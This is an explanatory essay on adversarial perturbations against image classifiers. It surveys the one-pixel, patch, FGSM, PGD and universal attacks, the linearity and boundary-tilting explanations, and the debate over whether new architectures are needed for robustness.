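# Adversarial perturbations spread across the whole image: why deep vision networks are sensitive to them, and whether a new architecture is needed

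## What is a non-local adversarial perturbation, and what is in dispute?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a trained model give a wrong answer. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to notice. It is often non-local, meaning that it covers the whole image, and it changes nearly every pixel by a tiny amount. A local perturbation is limited to a few pixels or one patch, and may be easy to see.

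Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition, are sensitive to both local and non-local perturbations. The non-local kind came to light when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported making a network misclassify every image tried, including a school bus that it labelled an ostrich. After more than a decade of work on the problem, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still describes it as a fundamental challenge for safety-critical uses. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame how networks are trained and others blame how they are designed, while some mathematical arguments suggest that part of the weakness would remain if either were changed.

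### Images, classifiers and receptive fields

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, so it takes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The list is a vector x, a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Two images are close together in that space when their numbers differ only slightly.

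A classifier is a function f that assigns such a point to one of a fixed set of labels. A deep network computes f in layers, each applying a fairly simple operation to the output of the layers before it. The last layer produces one score per class, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the network outputs the class with the highest probability. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's adjustable weights and y is the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y, so it is large when that probability is small.

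The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which a small change of weights raises the loss fastest, and training repeatedly steps the other way. Most attacks hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. That gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the effect on the loss of increasing that value slightly.

Two designs dominate computer vision. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so that a unit in the first layer depends only on a small window of pixels, and units in later layers combine the outputs of their neighbours below. The part of the image that can influence a given unit is its receptive field. For a simple chain of L layers, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width as

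r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁, summed over the layers l = 1 to L,

where kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l and sₗ its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Five layers with filters of width 3 and stride 1 give a field 11 pixels wide. With stride 2 throughout, the same five layers reach 63 pixels. Influence within the field is uneven, though: *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that it falls off roughly as a bell curve, so that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one.

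The other design is the vision transformer. As described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), it cuts the image into fixed-size patches, converts each patch into a vector and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention, in which every patch can use information from every other. A unit's receptive field can therefore span the whole image from the first attention layer, whereas convolution has trouble capturing long-range interactions, according to the survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021). This difference matters less by the final layer, because in both designs the answer can depend on pixels from all over the picture, so many tiny changes in different places can affect it together.

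### Measuring a perturbation

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is simply the number of values changed. An attacker's budget, ε, is the largest δ allowed under the chosen norm. Two changes to a CIFAR-10 image show how much the choice matters:

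| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 0.031 (about 8 of 255 brightness levels) | 0.031 | 1.72 | 3,072 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The two have almost the same Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 budget alone does not determine whether a perturbation is local. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 rules out the white pixel, so the attacker has to combine many small changes. An ℓ0 budget limits how many values change but not how much each one changes.

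Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the ℓ0 budget to a single pixel. Without using gradients, they evolved a population of 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour, for up to 100 rounds, guided only by the network's output probabilities. Changing one pixel was enough to change the answer on 22.6% to 35.2% of the original CIFAR-10 test images, depending on which of three convolutional networks they attacked. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, they succeeded with 16% of images. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, changed more pixels, about 0.5% of an ImageNet picture on average.

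A patch is also local, but it is larger and its maker doesn't need to hide it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker and placed it on a table beside a banana. The network's classification changed from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99%. Their suggested explanation, which is specific to patches, is that image classification allows only one label per picture, so a network must learn to pick out the most conspicuous item, and the sticker is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

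That explanation does not apply to a faint change spread across the image, and there is no reason to expect a network with one weakness to have the other. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. The remedies also differ, because a defence against patches can rely on most of the image being unchanged, while a non-local perturbation alters the whole image.

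### How attackers search and how defenders keep score

The standard way of finding a non-local perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ].

The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising. A single step of size ε gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method. The perturbation is non-local because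 nearly every pixel moves at every step.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the attacks tried within the budget. It is an upper bound on the true figure, because an image may survive only because the attacker searched badly. Many defences have proved weaker than reported for this reason. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily this happens. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but it moves the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel value, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.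 Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence hides the useful gradients but leaves the network as fragile as before.

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that stays the same when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses the network's internals, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the outputs it gets by querying the network. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test that any new defence should pass, not as the strongest possible attack.

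On the defenders' side the main tool is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images generated afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results.

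Attackers do not always need the target's gradients, because a perturbation made for one network often fools another. This property, called transfer, lets someone attack a system without access to its model (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016).

### The 2013 experiments

PGD fixes a budget for the perturbation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would work. For an image x and a wrong label l, they sought the r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) with a standard gradient-based optimiser and searched over the weight c. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pushes the network's output towards l.

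They tried this successfully on small networks for handwritten digits, on AlexNet (a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs) and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. For 64 AlexNet examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 255.

The effect of a perturbation depends far more on its direction than on its size. This is clearest on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, made for a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), the boundary between classes is far from a typical image in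 most random directions, but there are always some directions in which it is very near. Random noise almost never points in those directions, while an optimiser can find them easily.

Perturbations made for one network can also fool others, which suggests that they don't just exploit accidental flaws left by that network's training. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and making perturbations for a small network trained on the first half. They then fed the altered images to two other networks. One had different layer sizes but the same training data, and it misclassified 26.2% of them. The other had the same layer sizes but was trained on the second half, and it misclassified only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for Gaussian noise of equal strength. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the two error rates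 rose to 98% and 43%, while the error rate for random noise of the same strength stayed below 3%.

These were small networks without convolutions, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect's size in larger ones. But later work has confirmed that perturbations transfer between networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 convolutional and transformer models, even suggests that adversarial training may create weaknesses shared across architectures. Any explanation has to account for this sharing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an early attempt, attributes it to the largely linear behaviour of networks.

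### Two meanings of "local"

In the 2013 paper's phrase "non-local generalization prior", "local" means near a training example in the space of all possible images, and has nothing to do with how far a perturbation spreads over an image. Photographs of one object from two viewpoints may lie far apart in the space of images, since most of their pixels differ, yet deserve the same label. People had argued that depth helps a network generalise non-locally, by assigning sensible labels to regions that contain no training examples. They assumed that an image almost identical to a training example would receive the same label, but Szegedy and colleagues found that very small changes to an image can change its label.

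The perturbations in dispute are non-local in that they spread across the whole picture, but local in that the altered image remains very close to the original. People who say that a network fails "locally" may well be describing a perturbation that touches every pixel.

### Where the fault lies

People who think the remedy lies in training can point to the results of adversarial training on standard networks. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, and concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, which supports using bigger networks but not different ones. Andrew Ilyas, of a student research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also points to the data. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing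 magazine, he describes faint patterns in images that do predict the label but that a tiny change can hide or reverse. A network trained purely for accuracy is likely to use them because they improve its predictions. On this view, the sensitivity comes from the data and the loss, and the remedy is to change what the network is trained to do. The CIFAR-10 result weakens the case for training, however, because more than half the answers on those small photographs were still wrong or open to attack.

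Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, suggests that the problem may have no solution within existing architectures. He says they all use the same building blocks, and that even vision transformers use convolution to convert patches into vectors. He also objects to limiting perturbations by ℓp distance, because a slight rotation that people barely notice produces a large distance, while a change with a small distance can remove an important edge. He believes the focus on tiny perturbations has kept researchers working on models that were never expressive enough. His main evidence is human vision, which is accurate and far more robust than these models, though he grants that it isn't perfectly robust. This shows that a system can be both accurate and robust, but not that the brain's wiring is responsible, since people also differ from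 networks in what they learn from and how they learn. Borji calls the piece his personal take, and it reports no new architecture that achieves both.

Oscar Deniz of the Universidad de Castilla-La Mancha takes the same side, telling Communications of the ACM that the problem is "not in the data, but in the current forms of machine learning". According to the magazine, his analysis suggests that architectural enhancements may be necessary. But Deniz also describes adversarial examples as a side effect of a long-standing trade-off between accuracy and generalisation, which might persist in a new architecture.

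The remaining position, closely related to this one, is that some vulnerability is unavoidable. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that recent findings pointed to a possible "inherent weakness" of deep learning models. Some theorists have since gone further, arguing from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces that any classifier with a realistic error rate must have errors close to most of its inputs. If they are right about natural images, people should also be vulnerable in some form, and Borji's best evidence would be much weaker.

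Transfer does not decide between these camps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) interprets transfer as a sign that perturbations exploit the data distribution or the learning process rather than quirks of one model. But the networks also share most of their design, so a shared design flaw would explain transfer just as well.

The dispute over architecture also depends on what counts as a "fundamental" change. Here it means a change in the kind of computation that leads from image to label. One example is adding feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Feedback is abundant in the brain, and Borji suspects it is the most important thing missing from current networks. Adversarial training does not qualify, because it changes only the network's weights. Preprocessing, such as cleaning an image before it reaches the classifier,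 does not qualify either, because the classifier stays the same. Widening layers or adding more of them changes the architecture in the everyday sense, but it is not fundamental because the network still performs the same kinds of operations.

A new design usually comes with its own training recipe and often has more parameters, and any of these could explain an improvement in robust accuracy. Evidence for a fundamental change therefore has to come from comparisons that keep training, data and size as nearly equal as possible. It also has to come from attacks designed for the new mechanism, because an unfamiliar computation can mask gradients as easily as a badly scaled score can.

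## Why do many tiny changes add up to a large one?

Projected gradient descent moves nearly every value in an image by an amount too small to see, yet the network's classification can change completely. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this happens because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had attributed the problem to their extreme non-linearity. In their account, a classifier adds up contributions from a very large number of inputs, so an attacker who chooses the sign of every change can make all the contributions shift the output in the same direction.

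### The arithmetic of a linear score

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results, and chooses between two classes according to the sign of the total:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A perturbation δ shifts this score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no value may move by more than ε, each term is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that limit everywhere by setting δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), which raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. (To push the score down, the attacker reverses every sign.) The largest possible shift is therefore

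ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, while the shift grows with n.

Networks for ImageNet photographs often take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Suppose every weight has magnitude m and the budget is 4/255, or four brightness levels:

| Change to the image | Shift in the score |
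|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255, with its sign matched to the weight | 2,361m |
| Every value moves by 4/255, with a random sign | about 6m |
| One pixel swings over its full range in all three channels | at most 3m |

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a shift of εm√n, which is smaller than the aligned shift by a factor of √n ≈ 388. Changing a single pixel has an even smaller effect, although anyone can see the change. To match the effect of the faint aligned change, an attacker would have to change about 787 of the 50,176 pixels from one end of the range to the other.

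*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that the factor of √n between random and worst-case perturbations, measured by Euclidean length, also holds for nonlinear classifiers when the boundaries between classes are flat enough. The proof covers attackers who can search only some of the dimensions, too. An attacker limited to a randomly chosen 1% of them needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the worst-case one, which is still far shorter than random noise would have to be.

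A large shift changes the answer only if it carries the score past zero. For a linear classifier, the smallest budget that suffices is

ε* = |s(x)| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Most of the later argument concerns the numerator of this fraction. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the image's contributions to the score mostly cancel, as terms with random signs do, and s(x) is of order m√n. Then ε* is of order 1/√n, which is less than one brightness level for a photograph of this size. If the image's contributions add up as consistently as the attacker's do, ε* need not shrink as n grows.

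### The fast gradient sign method

Most parts of a deep network are nearly linear, although the whole network is not. The most common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a network is built from ReLUs and weighted sums, its scores are exactly linear in the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off, and the gradient takes the place of w. When a ReLU switches, the gradient changes, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. Designers chose such units because they are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that even networks with curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, are usually tuned to work where those functions are most linear.

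The linear argument then applies to the loss. For a small δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where g is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The worst change within an ℓ∞ budget is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

and it raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, the single-step form of PGD. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, it gives the true worst case.

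Such a crude attack should often fail if networks are highly non-linear, but it rarely failed in the 2014 experiments. A logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images attacked at ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, so the changes are quite visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify using such a large value by noting that each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink. In their ImageNet demonstration, a much less visible change of 0.007 per value altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network.

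They also examined linearity directly by moving from one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotting the network's ten scores. The scores followed conspicuously straight segments, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. One image is weak evidence, but the plot does not fit the older idea that adversarial images lie in tiny, scattered regions.

Broad regions of error would also help to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A perturbation raises another network's loss whenever it points even partly along that network's gradient, and networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the maxout network's adversarial digits to two shallow models. When both the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial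 basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linear behaviour does not explain all transferred mistakes.

Mathematicians have since proved much of the linear account for untrained networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) considers networks with random weights and one output, whose sign is the answer. It shows that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around a given input, so a step along the gradient, of order 1/√n times the input's length, flips the sign with high probability. The result requires a fixed depth, because a random ReLU network that is deep enough computes an almost constant function. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed an earlier limit on the width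 of the layers and allowed many other activation functions. Its proof needs near-linearity only along the gradient.

These theorems describe networks only at the start of training, before they have learned to give correct answers. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain as linear after training.

### Image size and the gradient

The worked example kept m fixed, but in practice weights are smaller when a unit has more inputs. Programmers usually draw the initial weights of a unit with n inputs at a typical size of 1/√n, so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the aligned shift is then ε√n rather than proportional to n. In the example it is about 6, compared with 0.016 for random signs. Aligned changes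 still produce a shift 388 times as large as random ones, but the shift grows more slowly with image size than the 2014 argument implied.

They then extend the result to deep networks by counting paths. The derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over every route through the network from that pixel to that output, and each route contributes the product of its weights. Take n inputs and two hidden layers with h₁ and h₂ units. There are h₁h₂ routes from a given pixel to a given output. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and about half the ReLUs are off, so each layer contributes a factor of 1 over its number of inputs. The expected square of the derivative is

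h₁h₂ × (1/n) × (1/h₁) × (1/h₂) = 1/n.

The layer widths cancel, so each of the gradient's n entries has a size of about 1/√n, whatever the network's widths or depth. An ℓ∞ attack combines the effects of all n entries, so it can raise the loss in proportion to √n. The same scaling holds for convolutional layers. It also holds for attacks measured in other ℓp norms, provided the budget grows with the image to keep the typical change per pixel constant.

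The proof assumes that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights, and that the weights average zero and are uncorrelated. These conditions hold well at initialisation but fail after training. The theorems also leave out residual connections, which most modern networks use to carry a layer's input past it unchanged. They cover only weighted sums and ReLUs, so they don't apply to the self-attention in vision transformers either.

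Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested what happens after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256. They did this by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on size, but the sum of the gradient's absolute entries grew in proportion to √n. Vulnerability grew with it, even though the test attacks changed each value by at most a fifth of a brightness level. Training on PGD attacks reduced this growth, at first with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the dependence on size had nearly gone.

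Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from the classifiers rather than the images, since higher resolution should make recognition easier. They contrast this with theorems that derive vulnerability from the geometry of the data by assuming that the data are spread far more evenly than photographs are. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that adversarial examples become easier to construct as images get larger, but leaves open whether the main cause is geometry and data or network architecture.

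Networks often shrink their internal images by skipping positions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues averaged neighbouring units instead, which made the networks more robust and left them about as accurate. The theory predicts smaller gradients with this change because averaging uses fixed weights that are smaller than random ones. However, training made the gradients about ten times larger than the theory predicted, so the networks were less robust than expected.

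### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear argument considers only how much the attacker shifts the classifier's score. If a larger image has the same distribution of pixel values and weights, the score of the original image also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same. They tested this on images of 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Enlarging the images from 28 to 200 pixels a side multiplied the number of pixels by more than 50, but the perturbation that fooled the classifier on 99% of test digits still had a typical size of about 0.16 per pixel.

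This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 result, since both experiments stretched small images. The weights may explain the difference. When one pixel becomes many copies, a classifier can divide the old weight among them without changing the score or the sum of the weights' magnitudes. The support vector machine, which Tanay and Griffin had regularised (penalised for large weights), had much the same weight pattern at both sizes. Ordinary training did not give the convolutional networks an equivalent solution, but strong PGD training came close to one.

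Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity and 10,000 inputs are not enough to make a classifier fragile. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If each of the right half's 5,000 weights is 1 and the boundary is at mid-grey, a white image scores 2,500 above the boundary, so ε* is 2,500/5,000 = 0.5. To change the answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would no longer call it white either.

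One explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a great deal in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. Imagine two classes lying side by side on a sheet of paper. An upright boundary between them is far from both. If the boundary tilts until it is almost flat against the sheet, it can still cross the paper along the same line, so every point on the paper keeps its label. But each point is now a short step from the boundary, in a direction off the paper in which ordinary images hardly vary.

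They calculate that such a tilt can have little effect on accuracy for normally distributed data. If the variance off the sheet is a millionth of the variance along it, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the points but reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its previous value.

Overfitting can cause the tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise and trained the classifier again. With regularisation, its weights stayed within about 3 degrees of the line joining the two class averages. Without it, the classifier fitted every noisy image, its weights turned by 87 degrees, and barely perceptible changes fooled it. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the angle from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest between those two angles, so some of the tilt improved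 accuracy.

These classifiers were all linear, and within each problem they had the same number of inputs, so Tanay and Griffin are right that the linear argument is incomplete. It explains how small changes accumulate, but it does not predict which trained classifiers will have weights that make the accumulation dangerous. Their extension to deep networks is only a hypothesis, based on the similar, noise-like appearance of the perturbations. Overfitting alone also does not easily explain why perturbations transfer between networks, because networks that overfit in different ways have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. Tanay and Griffin do not offer a remedy for deep networks either. In their tests, ordinary regularisation stopped working once they rescaled the inputs before training, and they were unsure whether anyone could regularise deep networks effectively.

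### Curved loss surfaces

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to predict the loss across the whole perturbation budget. Where the loss curves, that prediction can be wrong, and a single step may choose a poor perturbation. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that twenty steps of PGD do much more damage than one step of FGSM on ordinarily trained networks.

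Training against FGSM can increase the curvature of the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) plotted the loss of an ImageNet network trained this way, moving from each image along the network's own gradient sign and along a perpendicular direction taken from another network. The surface bent so sharply near the image that the network's own gradient pointed towards harmless changes, while the other network's direction still led to errors. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes training runs in which robustness suddenly drops to almost nothing while clean accuracy stays high, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

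A straight line approximates the loss poorly at larger budgets. PGD still works there because it recomputes the gradient after every small step, and each step still combines many small aligned changes. At small budgets, a straight line seems good enough. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared networks trained on one-step attacks, on PGD attacks and with a direct penalty on the gradient, all of them reached about the same balance between accuracy and vulnerability.

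### Would less linear networks resist?

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks could, in principle, resist these perturbations. A linear model cannot be constant around each training image and also give different images different outputs. A network with a large enough hidden layer can represent such a function, but ordinary training does not require it to.

Goodfellow and colleagues' example of a naturally resistant model was the RBF network, whose units respond strongly only near a stored point and fade in every direction away from it. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25 it still misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. That low confidence is useful, but it falls well short of giving the right answer. RBF units also generalise poorly, because they don't tolerate ordinary variation in the input. When Goodfellow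 and colleagues tried deeper models with similar quadratic units, every one that was non-linear enough to resist attack had a high error even on its training data. They concluded that the linearity that makes current networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable, and hoped that better optimisation methods would remove the trade-off.

Later evidence complicates this proposal. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* found that adversarial training makes the loss around an image more nearly linear, and that the resulting networks are harder to fool. Linearity is harmless if the slope is small. A robust network needs a small gradient near each image and larger changes in score between classes, and a ReLU network can represent that too.

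It is hard to make the small gradients carry over to new images. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images, and the gap widened in proportion to √n. PGD training did not close it. The researchers suggest that a network may drift back towards its large initial gradients on images unlike the training data. They suspect that the problem will require "genuinely new ideas", not just adjustments to present architectures.

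## Why can a single pattern fool a network on most images?

FGSM and PGD compute each perturbation from the gradient at a particular image, so the perturbation is fitted to that image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead computed a single faint pattern for each of six ImageNet networks. Adding the pattern to a photograph usually changed the network's answer, whatever the photograph showed. The linear argument explains why a well-chosen direction does more damage than a random one at a given image, but not why one direction should work at thousands of unrelated images.

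### Building a universal perturbation

A universal perturbation v stays within the budget, ‖v‖ ≤ ε, and changes the network's answer, f(x + v) ≠ f(x), for most natural images x. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, including images the network already misclassified.

The search for v uses a method for single images from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. For a linear two-class score s(x), the shortest route to the boundary runs along the weights, and its Euclidean length is

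|s(x)| / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

A network's boundary is not flat, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With many classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class and steps toward the nearest. The result may not be the shortest possible perturbation, but on GoogLeNet the average length was only 0.19% of the image's length. The figure for FGSM was 4.7%, although FGSM was at a disadvantage because it is designed for ℓ∞ budgets and had to use one step size large enough to fool 90% of the images.

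The universal perturbation then grows as the algorithm works through a sample of images:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image, x.
2. If the network still gives x + v its original label, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, and add that change to v.
3. If v is now over budget, project it back, as PGD does. Under an ℓ2 budget this means shrinking the whole pattern.
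4. Go on to the next image, and make further passes through the sample until the fooling rate reaches a chosen target.

Each step adjusts the pattern to fool the network on only one image, and a later step or a projection can undo its effect. The procedure therefore works only if the adjustments for different images are compatible.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues let each value change by up to 10 brightness levels out of 255 (the ℓ∞ budget). In separate tests, they instead limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. That length is about 15 times what DeepFool needs on average for a single image on CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, so a universal pattern requires a larger perturbation. They computed each pattern from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. The table gives the fooling rates under the ℓ∞ budget, to the nearest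 per cent. Each row is one pattern, and each column is a network under attack.

| Pattern made for | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93 | 74 | 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| VGG-F | 72 | 94 | 42 | 42 | 47 | 48 |
| VGG-16 | 56 | 63 | 78 | 73 | 63 | 57 |
| VGG-19 | 57 | 64 | 74 | 78 | 58 | 54 |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 84 | 51 |
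| GoogLeNet | 44 | 46 | 39 | 40 | 46 | 79 |

Even the weakest transfer, from GoogLeNet to VGG-16, changes 39% of answers. Transfer is strongest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. All six networks were trained on ImageNet, so the differences in transfer between pairs probably come more from design and training method than from the data.

A small sample of images is enough to find a pattern that works on new ones. A pattern computed from only 500 images, about one for every two ImageNet classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test images. Each network also has more than one such pattern. When the researchers shuffled the sample, they got patterns that looked alike but were almost perpendicular to one another as vectors.

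Retraining on the patterns helped only a little. After VGG-F had made five more passes through a training set in which half the images carried a universal perturbation, a newly computed pattern fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round the rate was 80.0%, and more rounds brought no improvement.

### Boundaries that face the same way

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so its direction gives the orientation of the boundary nearest that image. If these directions were unrelated across images, a fixed pattern would work no better than random noise on most of them. Random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on a typical photograph. The universal pattern changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels at a tenth of that length, while random vectors of the same length changed 10%.

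Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore looked for shared directions. They computed the smallest perturbation for each of many test images, scaled these to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of several perpendicular directions, starting with the most common. For a linear two-class classifier, only one singular value is non-zero, because the boundary is flat and every smallest perturbation lies along the same line. The values decline slowly when the columns are random, but they declined quickly for CaffeNet, so a small number of directions accounts for most of the smallest perturbations that carry natural images across its boundary.

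They then tested whether these directions could fool the network by themselves. They took the 100 most important ones, out of a space of roughly 150,000 dimensions, and drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace they span. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to compute the directions. This is good evidence that the shared subspace matters, though it comes from a single network, and 38% is well short of the algorithm's 85%. The algorithm presumably does better because it chooses the best direction within the subspace.

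Shared directions alone do not explain why one pattern fools a network on most images, because the pattern must also push each image the right way along them. If a flat boundary separates two classes, a fixed pattern that moves images of the first class across it moves images of the second class further from it, so the pattern cannot fool the classifier on most images of both. A single pattern can fool a network with a thousand classes partly because it sends images of many kinds to the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found several such dominant labels for GoogLeNet and suggested that they occupy large regions of image space.

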